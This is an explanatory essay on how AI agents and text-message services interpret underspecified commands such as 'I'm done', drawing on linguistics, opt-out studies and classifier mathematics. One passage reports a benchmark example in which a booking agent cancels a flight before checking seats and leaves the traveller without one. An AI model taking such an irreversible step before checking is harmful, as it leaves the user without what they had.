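# Ambiguous commands to AI systems: why "I'm done" can mean "end this session" or "end the whole program"

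## One message, several possible actions

An ambiguous command is an instruction to a computer system that fits more than one action. People give such commands when they talk to software the way they talk to each other, whether by text message, by voice, or in a chat with an AI agent (software built on a language model that can act as well as answer, for instance by deleting files or booking flights). Typical examples are "Stop", "cancel", "clean this up" and "I'm done". A human listener can usually work out the intended action from the situation, but software often has little besides the words to go on. Some of the actions that fit those words can do far more harm than others if they turn out to be wrong.

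Take a person in week five of a twelve-week coaching course that runs entirely over text messages. Every evening the system sends an exercise, the person works through it and replies, and a short exchange follows. One evening the person writes "I'm done". Nothing in that sentence names the thing that is over, so the message has several *readings*, that is, things it could mean in its situation:

- The person has finished the exercise. The system should mark it complete and send the next one.
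- The person has had enough for tonight. The system should go quiet, keep their place and pick up again tomorrow.
- The person wants to leave the course. The system should cancel the remaining weeks and take the phone number off its list.

Designers can easily miss that people also write "I'm done" when they feel they cannot go on. The system should then offer a crisis line or bring in a human, because a cheerful next exercise or a notice that the course has ended would be a bad reply to someone in that state.

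The three everyday readings differ in *scope*, which is how much an action covers. Marking the exercise complete affects one item. Stopping for the night ends a *session*, one sitting or conversation that the user can resume later. Leaving the course ends the *program*, the continuing arrangement to which all the sessions belong. The *intent* is what the user wants to happen. Engineers also use the word more narrowly, to mean a label ("exercise complete", "leave course") that a classifier, the component that sorts incoming messages, chooses from a fixed list. If the list has no label for what the user wants, the classifier cannot recognise it.

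Some text services attach very different actions to similar words. *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* (Glasgow, Knoepke and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that reminds patients in three Colorado health systems to refill their prescriptions. When a patient texts "done" to report a refill, the system pauses reminders about that medication for 30 to 90 days. A patient who texts "stop" is automatically withdrawn from the whole study. Someone who wrote "I'm done with these texts" would be asking to leave but using the word that pauses reminders. A research assistant reads and sorts replies that fit no category.

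*Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) counted 3,262 patients who answered the study's texts. Of these, 1,963 kept to the standard answers ("DONE", or a number in reply to a chatbot's question), 456 sent "STOP", and 843, about a quarter, wrote something in their own words. This last group includes both clear and unclear replies, and the published counts do not separate them.

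Designers of other systems have settled the meaning of "I'm done" by convention. Google's *Endings*, a guidance page for people who build conversational apps, treats the phrase as a request to end the conversation. It tells designers to honour the phrase, along with "I'm finished" and "forget it", and not to double-check unless the user would lose significant progress. This is sensible advice for an app where the conversation is the largest thing the user could be ending. On a coaching course, the user might instead mean to end the whole course, and the advice doesn't settle which of the two to end.

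### When the program is software

The same problem turns up in programming. Suppose a coding agent starts a test server while working with a user, and two of the user's colleagues connect to it. The user then writes "I'm done". The agent could take this to mean that the current task is complete, that the conversation is over, or that it should shut down everything it started, which would disconnect the colleagues.

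Whether leaving a session also stops the work varies between vendors, and sometimes within one product. According to Anthropic's *Agent view*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, a background session keeps running after a user opens it and then leaves, even by typing "/exit". The command "/stop" stops it. Background commands started by an ordinary session seem to follow the opposite rule. Claude Code cleans these up on exit, according to Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?*, a vendor's blog post that relays the official documentation secondhand. A user who has learned one rule could reasonably expect it to apply in both cases.

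In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, a thread on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, a user complains that a development server keeps running after its terminal window is gone. The suggested workarounds differ in scope. One kills only the process occupying a given port. Another kills every development server of that type, which frees the port but also stops any other project the user is running.

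Docker's documentation for its *Background Jobs Tool*, which lets agents run long jobs, advises stopping servers "when they are no longer needed". When a user says "I'm done", the agent learns that this person no longer needs the server, but it has heard nothing from the colleagues who may still need it.

### From message to action

An AI system receives a message, assigns it an intent, chooses a scope, and then either acts or asks a question. Separating these four steps makes it easier to see where a failure comes from. Simple services combine them into a single rule. *Predicting Attrition in a Text-Based Nutrition Education Program* (Grutzmacher, 2019) analysed a program for parents in which the platform treated any reply containing the word "stop" as a request to leave and immediately removed the parent from the list. Applied literally, that rule would have removed a parent who answered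 a recipe tip with "the kids can't stop eating this".

A system may receive a message without its *context*, meaning the earlier turns, the system's last question, the state of the task, the user's history and anything else outside the message that affects its meaning. Some systems drop context by design. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied logs from a chat service that kept no memory of earlier conversations. One of the mistaken expectations they identified in users' prompts was that the assistant would remember those conversations.

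A message can also be misread because it arrives late. Suppose the person on the course types "I'm done" to report tonight's exercise, but the phone network delivers it a few minutes later, just after the system has asked "Would you like to continue with the course?" The message now looks like a decision to quit. Anthropic's Claude Code handles a smaller version of this problem on Windows. When a left arrow key press arrives within about half a second of a background session opening, the terminal may be redelivering a press from before the session opened. Claude Code therefore stays in the session, shows a notice that the key press is ambiguous, and waits for another.

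**Intent.** The system can assign the wrong intent to a message. Planet DDS, which sells software to dental practices, gives an example on its support pages. Reminder texts invited patients to reply "Cancel" to cancel an appointment. But "cancel" is also one of the words that the messaging system treats as a request to stop texting, so patients who only wanted to skip a check-up accidentally opted out of all texts. The company suggests changing the question, for example by asking for "Reschedule" or "N", so that no expected answer is also an opt-out word.

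The system can also miss the user's intent. *A National Health and Wellness SMS Text Message Program* reports that 62 of 838 participants opted out of a text service for breast cancer survivors in Australia. Forty-eight replied "STOP" and 14 asked to leave in their own words. A system that recognised only the keyword would have kept texting those 14, more than a fifth of those who opted out.

"I'm done" can also express distress, which is harder to detect than a request to end the session or the program. *A Text Message Intervention for Adolescents With Depression and Their Parents* describes a pilot service in which a reply containing any of eight words (help, suicide, kill, hurt, die, pills, gun, please) triggered an automatic message with crisis resources. "Please stop texting me" would trigger that message because it contains "please", but "I'm done" would not. Longer lists help only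 to a limited extent. For *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test set for recognising suicide risk in Chinese group chats, the developers compiled 3,508 explicit and indirect expressions but still collected the messages before and after each suspicious one, because single messages gave them too little information.

A correct label can also leave out the user's reason for stopping. *User Experiences With an SMS Text Messaging Program for Smoking Cessation*, an interview study of people who had left such a program, found that more than half had opted out because they had failed to quit, and some because they had succeeded. Both groups wanted the texts to end, so a system that handles both as "leave course" does what they asked. But a message congratulating everyone who left would be wrong for those who had failed to quit.

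**Scope.** A system can correctly understand that a person wants something to end and still end too much or too little. *The SmokefreeTXT (SFTXT) Study* used one command with two scopes. Participants who texted "STOP" in the two weeks before their assigned quit date left the study entirely. Those who texted it after that date stopped receiving coaching texts but still got survey invitations, and had to contact the study director to leave completely. The researchers split the command this way because people who left early would never have received the treatment under study. For participants, though, the effect of the same word changed on a date that mattered to the study's design.

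**Acting or asking.** Whether or not a system has settled the intent and scope of a message, it must choose a response, which may be to do nothing. Three vendors of text-messaging software handle unclear exit requests differently. Under Attentive's *Fuzzy opt-outs*, a message that hints at leaving without using a recognised keyword triggers a reply asking the subscriber to text "STOP" if they want to opt out. Recart's *Introducing AI powered unsubscribe intent detection* describes a classifier that reads free text such as "I don't want these anymore" and unsubscribes the sender directly. Under Ushur's *SMS Intent Recognition & Opt-Out Feature*, a clear request in ordinary words removes the sender, while an ambiguous one gets no reply. If a person texted "I'm done" to three shops, one might therefore ask them to confirm, another might unsubscribe them and the third might not reply. Silence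 is probably the worst of these for the person, who cannot tell whether the request worked.

An agent with tools can also go wrong by acting before it checks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that they should decline or ask about. In one example, a user tells a travel-booking agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds that no suitable seat is available, and reports the problem to a traveller who now has no flight. Each part of the instruction was clear, but the agent acted in the wrong order. It could have checked the available seats first without affecting the booking.

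Some developers add a check before this last step. Docker's tool labels each command safe, destructive or unknown, and the session's safety setting then determines whether the command runs, prompts the user or fails. This guards against dangerous commands, but it may not catch an ordinary command with an unwelcome effect, because the text of a command to stop a server doesn't show who is connected to it.

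### Two errors that do not cost the same

A *consequential action* is one that is difficult or impossible to undo if the user did not want it. Not every action that changes something is consequential. Liu and colleagues separate tools that only look things up or verify them from tools that alter the state of the world, which is a useful first filter. But marking an exercise complete also alters the state of the world, and a single tap can reverse it. Pausing until tomorrow is nearly as harmless. Removing someone from the course is consequential, partly because the operator may have no way to put them back. According to OneSignal's *SMS consent keyword management*, a sender cannot resubscribe a person who has used one of the default exit keywords. The person has to text "START", "UNSTOP" or "YES" to the same number. Someone whom the system removed by mistake must therefore notice that the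 texts have stopped, realise why, and learn which word to send.

The system on the coaching course can make two kinds of error about leaving. It can end the course for someone who didn't want to leave, an *unwanted exit*, or keep contacting someone who has left, a *missed exit*. An unwanted exit is hard to notice. A person who meant "I've finished the exercise" gets no exercise the next day and may conclude that the course was shorter than they thought. The operator's records show an ordinary departure, so nobody investigates. A missed exit is obvious to the person, who gets another unwanted text every evening and can at least complain or try another word. But it makes them ask again and overrides a decision that was theirs to make.

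Missed exits can be invisible to the operator too. *Use of a Text Message Program* describes a 14-week diabetes program that participants could formally leave only by texting "stop". Some probably just quit reading, according to the paper, and the system went on counting them as enrolled. Formal departures rose slightly in weeks 4, 8 and 12, when the system sent out instructions for leaving. Grutzmacher found a much stronger pattern among the parents in the nutrition program. In the simplest model, the rate of leaving after a message with exit instructions was about fifty times the rate after a nutrition tip, though the ratio shrank sharply once the analysis included other factors. The reminders may have put the idea of leaving into people's heads. Or some people may have wanted to leave for weeks without knowing how, in which case every text they received in the meantime was a missed exit.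 Neither program's figures are enough to show which explanation is right, and an operator who judges a program by its retention rate has little incentive to find out.

Which error is worse depends on what the system would be ending. Leaving the test server running wastes some computing power and occupies a port until somebody shuts it down, while stopping it interrupts two people who weren't part of the conversation. A cautious agent would leave it running. On the coaching course, however, continuing means texting a person who may have just asked for the texts to end, so leaving things unchanged is not a safe choice there.

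## What the words leave open

Someone who found "I'm done" on a scrap of paper would learn very little from it. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) uses the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice" to show how much a listener can learn from words alone. A listener who knows English but not the circumstances can tell that the sentence is about a male person or animal who either cannot shake off a bad habit or has part of his body stuck in a tool. To know fully what the speaker said, the listener also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and which kind of vice the speaker meant.

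The phone number on a text message usually shows who "I" is, and the timestamp shows when they wrote. "Done" can also mean exhausted or at the end of one's strength, so the message can express distress. Even if the system correctly interprets "done" as "finished", the person could want the next exercise or want to be taken off the list. The linguist Craige Roberts writes in *Solving for Interpretation* (2011) that what a listener can build from words and grammar alone "radically underdetermines" what a speaker means. "I'm done" leaves open what the person is done with, whether they are reporting a fact or asking for something, how far the request extends, and how long it holds.

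### Four open points

"Done" often comes with a phrase that names the finished thing, as in "done with exercise 3" or "done stretching". Grammarians call this phrase the complement. English speakers can leave it out when they expect the listener to supply it, and listeners are good at filling in much larger gaps. In an example from Roberts, Stefanie often eats out on business trips. If she doesn't know the city, "where" usually depends on restaurant ratings. Readers understand "where" as "where she eats out" because the previous sentence was about eating out. The complement of "I'm done" may also be in an earlier message, or it may not be in the conversation at all if the person has been thinking about the whole course while the system was sending breathing exercises.

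"I'm done" could also be a report that the exercise is complete or a request for the system to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the similar example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction or an order.

People often make requests without wording them as requests. When someone asks "Could you close the door?", the listener usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. The philosopher John Searle analysed such *indirect speech acts* in 1975. According to a summary from the publisher John Benjamins, his analysis splits the utterance into a primary act, which the speaker ultimately intends, and a secondary act, which they use to perform it. Here the primary act is a request and the secondary act is a question. The words keep their ordinary meaning, but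 the speaker means something more by them. "Can you reach the salt?" works as a request because asking for the salt only makes sense if the listener can reach it.

With "I'm done", the secondary act is a statement that gives a reason for stopping and leaves the listener to infer the request. A system that handled only the literal content would record that the person had finished something, then text them again the next evening. In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, an early computer science paper, Allen and Perrault argue that designers need to know what people do with their utterances, especially when a system is meant to help the user with a task.

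Even when a person clearly wants something to stop, the system has to work out how much to stop. Speakers regularly use words that cover more than they mean. "Everyone has signed the card" usually means everyone in the office. Linguists call this *domain restriction*, because context limits the set of things that a word like "everyone" ranges over. Roberts shows that it also affects words like "always" and "will". On its own, "The birds will get hungry" is an unconditional prediction. After "If Edna forgets to fill the birdfeeder, she will feel very bad", the prediction covers only the case where she forgets.

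"I'm done" has no word like "everyone", whose range depends on context, but a listener who takes it to mean "I'm done with all these texts" adds one. "All" could then mean all of tonight's texts or all the texts the course will ever send. Even a person who writes "Stop all messages" could conceivably mean only the five that arrived this evening.

Finally, the request could be temporary or permanent. Roberts counts tense among the things that context restricts. Someone who declines dinner by saying "I've eaten" is talking about this evening. The present tense in "I'm done" is just as flexible, since either "for tonight" or "forever" can follow it.

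How long a request lasts is separate from how much it covers. Someone going on holiday may want to pause the whole course for two weeks, while someone else may want to permanently drop one exercise that hurts their knee. Neither request would fit the labels "stop for tonight" or "leave the course".

### How people fill the gaps

People settle all this so quickly that they rarely notice. Grice starts his explanation by observing that conversation is usually a joint activity with a shared purpose. His *cooperative principle* is that participants expect each other's contributions to fit that purpose at the current stage of the conversation. He compares it to baking a cake together. Handing someone an oven cloth while they are mixing ingredients would be puzzling, although the same cloth would be welcome later.

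Grice lists more specific *maxims* under this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. Listeners assume that speakers roughly follow these maxims and use that assumption to work out what they mean. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison would be pointless if the speaker meant only its literal content, so the listener looks for a reason to mention it, such as that the friend might be tempted to steal.

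Suppose a user says "I'm done" twenty minutes after being given a twenty-minute exercise. If we assume the remark is relevant, it more likely means that the exercise is finished. Assuming that people give enough information supports the same reading, because someone quitting a course they had paid for would probably say more. This second inference is weak, though, because someone fed up with a course may not feel like cooperating with it.

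Grice also describes an understanding that a joint activity will continue until both sides are willing to end it: "You do not just shove off." Between friends, "I'm done" would then be a proposal to wrap up, and the other person would normally answer it. Building this expectation into a coaching system would be a mistake, because a subscriber doesn't need the system's agreement to leave. Grice doubted that the idea fits every kind of exchange, and named quarrels and letter writing as exceptions.

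To reason about what is relevant, the listener needs to know what the speaker takes for granted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term *common ground* for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share and rely on each other to share. Their main claim is that people have to keep working to maintain it. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then gives some evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan didn't succeed in asking his question until Barbara had cleared up what he said.

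A system often shows how it understood a message just by making a sensible next move. If the coaching system answers "I'm done" with exercise 4, the person can see how it interpreted the message and correct any misunderstanding. "See you tomorrow" would show a different interpretation.

Clark and Brennan add that people seek only as much evidence as their current purpose requires. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don, who emails a colleague to suggest lunch at a restaurant. If Don hates being stood up, he will want a definite reply before he counts the lunch as arranged, but if he plans to be at the bar there anyway, he will accept weaker evidence. By the same logic, a system needs less evidence to mark an exercise complete than to end somebody's course.

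Common ground can include a great deal, from last week's messages to the rules of the course, and most of it has no bearing on a given reply. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, proposes a way to narrow it down. She treats conversation as a game in which the participants keep a shared score, organised around the *questions under discussion*, which are those they are currently trying to answer. She represents each question as a set of alternatives, roughly its possible answers. A listener looks for the interpretation of a reply that helps choose between them.

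A host who needs more chairs for a dinner party hears that John has four. In Roberts's account, the host will understand that John has at most four if they need exactly six more, but at least four if they need exactly four. The question being answered can even supply content that seems absent from the words. In François Recanati's *Literal Meaning*, someone asked whether they can cook replies "I am French", which in that setting means yes.

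### "I'm done" after three different messages

The question under discussion can fill all four gaps in "I'm done" at once. The table shows the most likely reading after each of three messages from the coaching system.

| The system's last message | Done with what | Report or request | How far it extends | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finished exercise 3?" | The exercise | Report | One exercise | The exercise stays finished |
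| "Shall we go on?" | Tonight's work | Request to stop | One session | Until tomorrow |
| "Your next payment is due" | The course | Request to cancel | The whole program | For good |

If the system asks "Finished exercise 3?", the reply "I'm done" is easy to interpret, because the question has only two answers and "I'm done" clearly gives one of them. "Shall we go on?" is a worse question because it could refer to tonight's exercises or to the whole course. In the middle of a session, the timing favours tonight's exercises. At the end of week six, "I'm done" starts to look like a decision to leave the course.

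The payment notice implicitly raises the question of whether the person will pay for another month. "I'm done" most naturally means that they won't, but it could also mean that they have just paid, particularly if the notice contained a payment link. The system could check its payment records before interpreting the reply, which would require nothing from the user.

The system's last message is strong evidence of what a reply means, but people don't always answer it. The psychology magazine In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes a friend who has been talking about the author of a book and then asks whether "she" is from New York. He has switched to a singer without saying so, and his listener will probably think he still means the author. Grice admitted that he found it exceedingly difficult to say how relevance should allow for legitimate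 changes of subject. Someone on the course could likewise ignore "Finished exercise 3?" and announce a decision they have been considering for two weeks. This is probably rare compared with answering the question, but a system that treats every reply as an answer to its last message will miss it.

### Ambiguous, vague or incomplete

In everyday English, almost any unclear command can be called "ambiguous", but philosophers and linguists use the word more narrowly. *Ambiguity*, an encyclopedia entry by Bach (1998), lists vagueness, unclarity, inexplicitness and indexicality (how the reference of words like "I" changes with the speaker) as things that people confuse with ambiguity. For commands to software, it helps to distinguish three problems.

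A command is *ambiguous* in the narrow sense if its words or grammar have several distinct meanings. The ambiguity can come from a single word, such as LibreTexts' example in *Lexical ambiguity* of "case", which can mean a container or a legal proceeding. It can also come from sentence structure. "Delete the drafts and the notes from Monday" could mean Monday's drafts and Monday's notes, or every draft plus Monday's notes. Each reading is definite, and a system that chooses the wrong one may delete months of drafts.

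A *vague* command has one meaning with unclear borders. "Delete the old photos" clearly covers photos from twenty years ago and excludes this morning's, but no exact age makes a photo old, so some photos are borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives such cases as the usual mark of vagueness. It uses "bald" as an example of a word that is vague but not obviously ambiguous, and "bat" as one that is ambiguous but not vague.

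An *underspecified* command leaves out something that the system must settle before it can act. "Set an alarm" has a clear meaning and no borderline cases, but nobody can carry it out without a time. The encyclopedia's example is a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he is going to visit one of his sisters. Every word is clear, but the listener still doesn't know which city he will visit. In another example, a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should come raw or cooked. The setting supplies that detail, because customers expect cooked meat from a restaurant and raw meat from a butcher.

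Apart from the separate sense of "exhausted", "I'm done" is mainly underspecified rather than ambiguous. "Finished" means the same thing whether the person has finished an exercise or a course. The system therefore needs to find the missing information, and a better dictionary or a finer threshold would not help it much. A benchmark for AI agents by Liu and colleagues makes a similar distinction, with separate categories for a missing parameter and an ambiguous action.

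### "Stop", "cancel it" and "clean up my Gmail"

The same analysis shows why some short commands cause more trouble than others. "Stop" is almost always a request, apart from its joking use between friends, so the system rarely has to determine whether it is a report. But it doesn't specify what to stop or for how long.

Sometimes only one reading of a command fits the situation. Roberts discusses the instruction "Remove the rabbit from the hat", given to someone who can see two rabbits and two hats, with only one of the rabbits in a hat. Since nobody can remove a rabbit from a hat that it isn't in, the listener knows which rabbit and which hat the instruction refers to. "Stop" likewise only makes sense for something that is going on, so the command is clear if a smart speaker is playing one song and doing nothing else. On the coaching course, an exercise, a session and a twelve-week program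 may all be going on at once, each inside the next, so this doesn't narrow the choice.

"Cancel it" seems more explicit because it mentions an object, but the system still has to work out what "it" refers to. That is not always the last thing the user mentioned, as an example from Roberts shows. One person asks what is wrong with John and adds that he was talking to Mack earlier. The other answers, "He found a dent in his fender." "He" refers to John because the question was about John, even though Mack was mentioned last.

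Software could easily cancel the wrong event when someone writes, "I can't make Thursday's coaching call. I've got a dentist's appointment. Cancel it." The person wants to cancel the call but mentioned the appointment last, and an assistant with access to the whole calendar could cancel either one. If the call happens every Thursday, the assistant must also decide whether to cancel this week's call or the entire series, because "it" could mean either.

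"Clean up my Gmail" is the hardest of the three, even though it names its object. It is vague because no sharp border separates clutter from mail worth keeping. The method is underspecified, since deleting, archiving, sorting and unsubscribing would all leave the account tidier. The scope is also unclear, because "my Gmail" could mean the inbox or every message in the account, including those the user has carefully filed. The user could also want either a one-time cleanup or a rule that applies to future mail too.

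A human assistant who had worked for the user for years could guess some of this. A new assistant would have to ask, even after reading the whole conversation, because the missing information is about the user's habits and preferences. Replies like "I'm done" are easier to interpret, since the conversation often contains the answer.

### Should people just be clearer?

One could object that the fault lies with the user. Grice himself tells speakers to avoid ambiguity, and the person on the course could have written "I have finished exercise 3. Please send exercise 4 and keep me enrolled." This is fairly easy in a text message, because the writer can take time to revise it before sending. In conversation, as Clark and Brennan note, a long pause can suggest that the speaker has dropped out or means something unflattering, so people talk before they have found the best words.

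But Grice also told speakers to be brief, and the long version would be an odd reply to "Finished exercise 3?" because it answers two questions that nobody asked. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, from the start of an utterance until both accept that the listener has understood it. A rough utterance that the listener can easily complete may therefore be better than a perfect one. In one of their examples, a speaker gets stuck on "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener supplies the name of the pest, and they move on. By this standard, "I'm done" is an efficient answer to a question that both sides can see.

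Speakers can also know too little about their listener to judge what they need to say. Clark and Brennan describe a person identifying an abstract figure for a partner as "the person ice skating that has two arms?" The rising tone invites the partner to say if the description isn't good enough. Someone typing can add a question mark, but has no reason to if they don't realize the system will misunderstand.

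A brief command fails when the speaker wrongly assumes that both sides share the context it depends on. In Brennan's example, Don wants to put two files into a public folder for his supervisor. He types "copy report.97 public" and then "copy budget.97 public". Each time the computer shows a bare prompt, which he takes to mean that the copy worked. But he has forgotten to create the folder, so the computer copies the report into a new file called "public" and then overwrites it with the budget. More careful wording wouldn't have helped, because Don's commands were exact and the computer did what they specified. He thought the folder existed, and nothing on the screen showed that it didn't.

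Current AI models can recover far more than Don's computer could, but they are still much better at using words than surroundings. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on scenes in which people speak to an assistant, or seem to. The strongest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered 82.9% of the important details that the spoken request supported, but only 44.7% of those that depended on sights, sounds or earlier conversation. It also responded to 40.6% of the scenes in which nobody was asking it for anything.

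These figures probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary requests. To get hard cases, the researchers rejected scripts for context-dependent scenes if the words alone revealed the user's intent. Most of the scenes were synthetic, and all involved audio or video, which a text-message course does not. The gap is still relevant to the objection, because users cannot easily tell which parts of a situation a model has taken into account, and a fluent reply may well lead them to assume that it has taken everything into account.

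The objection is right about some messages. Under Roberts's principle of *Retrievability*, a cooperative speaker must have good reason to expect that the listener can work out what they mean. If a person texts "I'm done" after three days of silence, with no recent question to answer, most human readers couldn't work out the meaning either. But someone who sends it directly below "Finished exercise 3?" has good reason to expect the system to understand, because the system asked the question and it is still on screen. If the component that sorts incoming messages never receives that question, only the people who built the system are in a position to know.

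## What a single-message classifier cannot know

On many chat services, the first component to handle a reply like "I'm done" is a classifier that receives only that reply. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that the major platforms for building chatbots work this way, and that few developers have adopted the available methods for including the conversation. All four researchers work for Rasa, a chatbot software company, and were presenting their own new method. Training can improve such a *single-message classifier* on most messages, but it soon reaches a limit with "I'm done" because people who want different things send exactly the same words.

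### From a message to an action

To build a classifier for the coaching course, a developer writes a list of labels, such as "exercise complete", "stop for tonight" and "leave course", and collects example messages for each. Training adjusts the classifier to label as many examples correctly as possible. The classifier then converts each new message into numbers and calculates a raw score for every label.

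A formula called *softmax* then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If "I'm done" gets raw scores of 3, 1.75 and 1.05 for the three labels, the final scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. *An Efficient Approach to Encoding Context for Spoken Language Understanding* (Gupta, Rastogi and Hakkani-Tür, 2018) uses this formula and chooses the label with the highest score.

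This method assumes that a message has only one intent. A classifier that allows for several ("book me a table and a taxi") scores each label separately and accepts every label above a *threshold*. *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (Ahmad, Kowol and colleagues, 2025) tested nine thresholds on messages set aside for the purpose, and 0.5 worked best.

A threshold is also useful when the system must choose a single label. If the highest-scoring label is above the threshold, the system carries out that label's action. Otherwise it does something safer, such as asking the user or passing the message to a person. With the scores above, the coaching system would mark the exercise complete and send the next one if the threshold were 0.6, but would ask the user if it were 0.8.

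The classifier gives the same words the same scores every time, so either every "I'm done" passes the threshold or none does. No threshold can accept the message from people who have finished an exercise and reject it from people who are leaving.

### One hundred messages

Suppose the operator of the course collects 100 messages that read exactly "I'm done" and later learns what each sender wanted. The table sorts these invented messages by what came just before each one. For simplicity, it leaves out messages sent in distress.

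| What came before | Finished the exercise | Stop for tonight | Leave the course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exercise prompt | 56 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| Open chat | 10 | 13 | 2 | 25 |
| A complaint about reminders | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| All messages | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

A single-message classifier can learn only from the bottom row. It must treat all 100 messages alike, so it does best by labeling every one "exercise complete", which is wrong 30 times. Choosing labels at random in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 would produce about 46 errors. A million more examples would let the developer estimate the 70% more precisely, but they wouldn't change it. A larger model wouldn't help either, because the words don't contain the information that separates the three groups.

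A classifier that also receives the preceding event can make a different guess for each type of event. Its best guess is "exercise complete" after an exercise prompt, with 4 errors; "stop for tonight" in open chat, with 12; and "leave course" after a complaint, with 8. This reduces the total from 30 errors to 24.

The chance that a person wants to leave depends heavily on context. It is 10% across all messages, but 1.7% after an exercise prompt, 8% in open chat and 47% after a complaint about reminders. A system that uses only the 10% figure will greatly overestimate the chance after an exercise prompt and greatly underestimate it after a complaint about reminders.

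Context also changes the kind of error. The single-message classifier never chooses "leave course", so it misses all ten people who want to leave and removes nobody by mistake. A system that acted on every best guess made with context would miss only three of the ten, but would remove eight people who wanted to stay. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, and a system that can ask users what they meant doesn't have to make either.

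Counting errors also hides how unsure the system should be. *Entropy* measures this. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that someone would need to ask to learn the answer, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and three equally likely intents have about 1.58. The formula multiplies each probability *p* by the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p* and adds up the results:

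*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

The three terms for the bottom row of the table are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.16 bits. The same calculation gives 0.41 bits after an exercise prompt, 1.31 in open chat and 1.53 after a complaint. The average, weighted by how often each situation occurs, is 0.80 bits, so knowing the situation removes about 0.36 bits of uncertainty.

In two of the three situations, though, context increases the uncertainty. After a complaint, the three intents are almost equally likely, so a system that learns about the complaint should become less sure of what "I'm done" means. Context therefore helps the system identify which messages to be careful with, a benefit that accuracy figures miss.

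The system could reduce the remaining 0.80 bits of uncertainty by also looking at how long the person had spent on the exercise, or whether they had opened it at all. Some uncertainty would probably remain however much information it used, because people sometimes write "I'm done" before deciding what they want.

### Why a high score can mislead

An ambiguous message can still get a high score, because the score depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on the words. In the table, "exercise complete" gets 0.70, which is low enough to suggest ambiguity. In a course where 95% of the "I'm done" messages followed an exercise prompt and 5% followed a complaint, with the same proportions of intents in each situation as in the table, the score would rise to about 0.90. After a complaint, however, the chance that the person had merely finished an exercise would still be only 27%.

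The classifier's scores are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often its labels are right. Of the messages it scores at 0.90, 90% really have the intent it assigned. But its errors are concentrated among people who have just complained, and an average over all messages doesn't reveal that.

Scores can also be high because of how people labelled the training examples. If annotators read each message on its own, most might well label "I'm done" as "exercise complete", and the classifier could learn to give it a score close to 1. The score would then reflect how often the annotators made the same guess. To find out what the senders wanted, the operator would have to look at what happened next, or ask them.

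Softmax also causes a problem because it divides a total of 1 among the listed labels, even if none of them fits. When someone writes "I'm done" in despair, the message still gets three scores that add up to 1, and one of them has to be the highest.

### What a fixed list of labels discards

Even a correct label carries less information than the message. Bocklisch and colleagues point out that reducing a message to an intent loses salient details, and that a later component, the dialogue manager, has to put the context back. Suppose a system asks "Would you like to proceed?" and the user replies "yes". The classifier labels the reply "affirm", and the dialogue manager can use the stored question to work out what the user has agreed to.

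A single-message classifier can work without context if another component has it. In a coaching course, for example, the classifier could label "I'm done" simply as "finished", and the dialogue manager could check its records for an open exercise. This works only if the label doesn't specify what is finished. If the classifier outputs "exercise complete", nothing in the label indicates to the dialogue manager that the person might have meant the course.

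Some messages don't match any single label. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who writes "I lost my wallet", which could call for freezing a card, replacing one, or both. Another customer might write only "card" and, when asked what they want to do with it, reply "cancel". Neither word indicates an intent by itself. Here "cancel" means cancelling the card, but elsewhere in the same conversation it could mean abandoning the task.

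Their alternative gives a language model the whole transcript and the state of the current task. The model writes short commands, such as to start the card-cancelling procedure or to ask the user which of several procedures they want, and ordinary software carries them out. When the system asks "Are you traveling in economy class?" and the user answers "sadly", the model records a yes.

The team built the same banking assistant both ways and ran 71 test conversations. The new version passed 68 and the one based on intents passed 34. Context may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions differ in much more than their use of it. The new one used GPT-4 and came with ready-made procedures for corrections and interruptions. The developers also wrote the tests themselves and used them as a guide while building both versions. They warn readers not to rely too heavily on the figures.

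Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp that students use mainly in West Africa, is a case much closer to the coaching course. New students first had a scripted conversation about the history of mathematics in Africa. Many wanted to get on with the maths and grew frustrated when the chatbot steered them back to the script. In *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Cutler, Levonian and Christie (2025) therefore built classifiers to separate messages that continued the lesson from messages that asked for something else.

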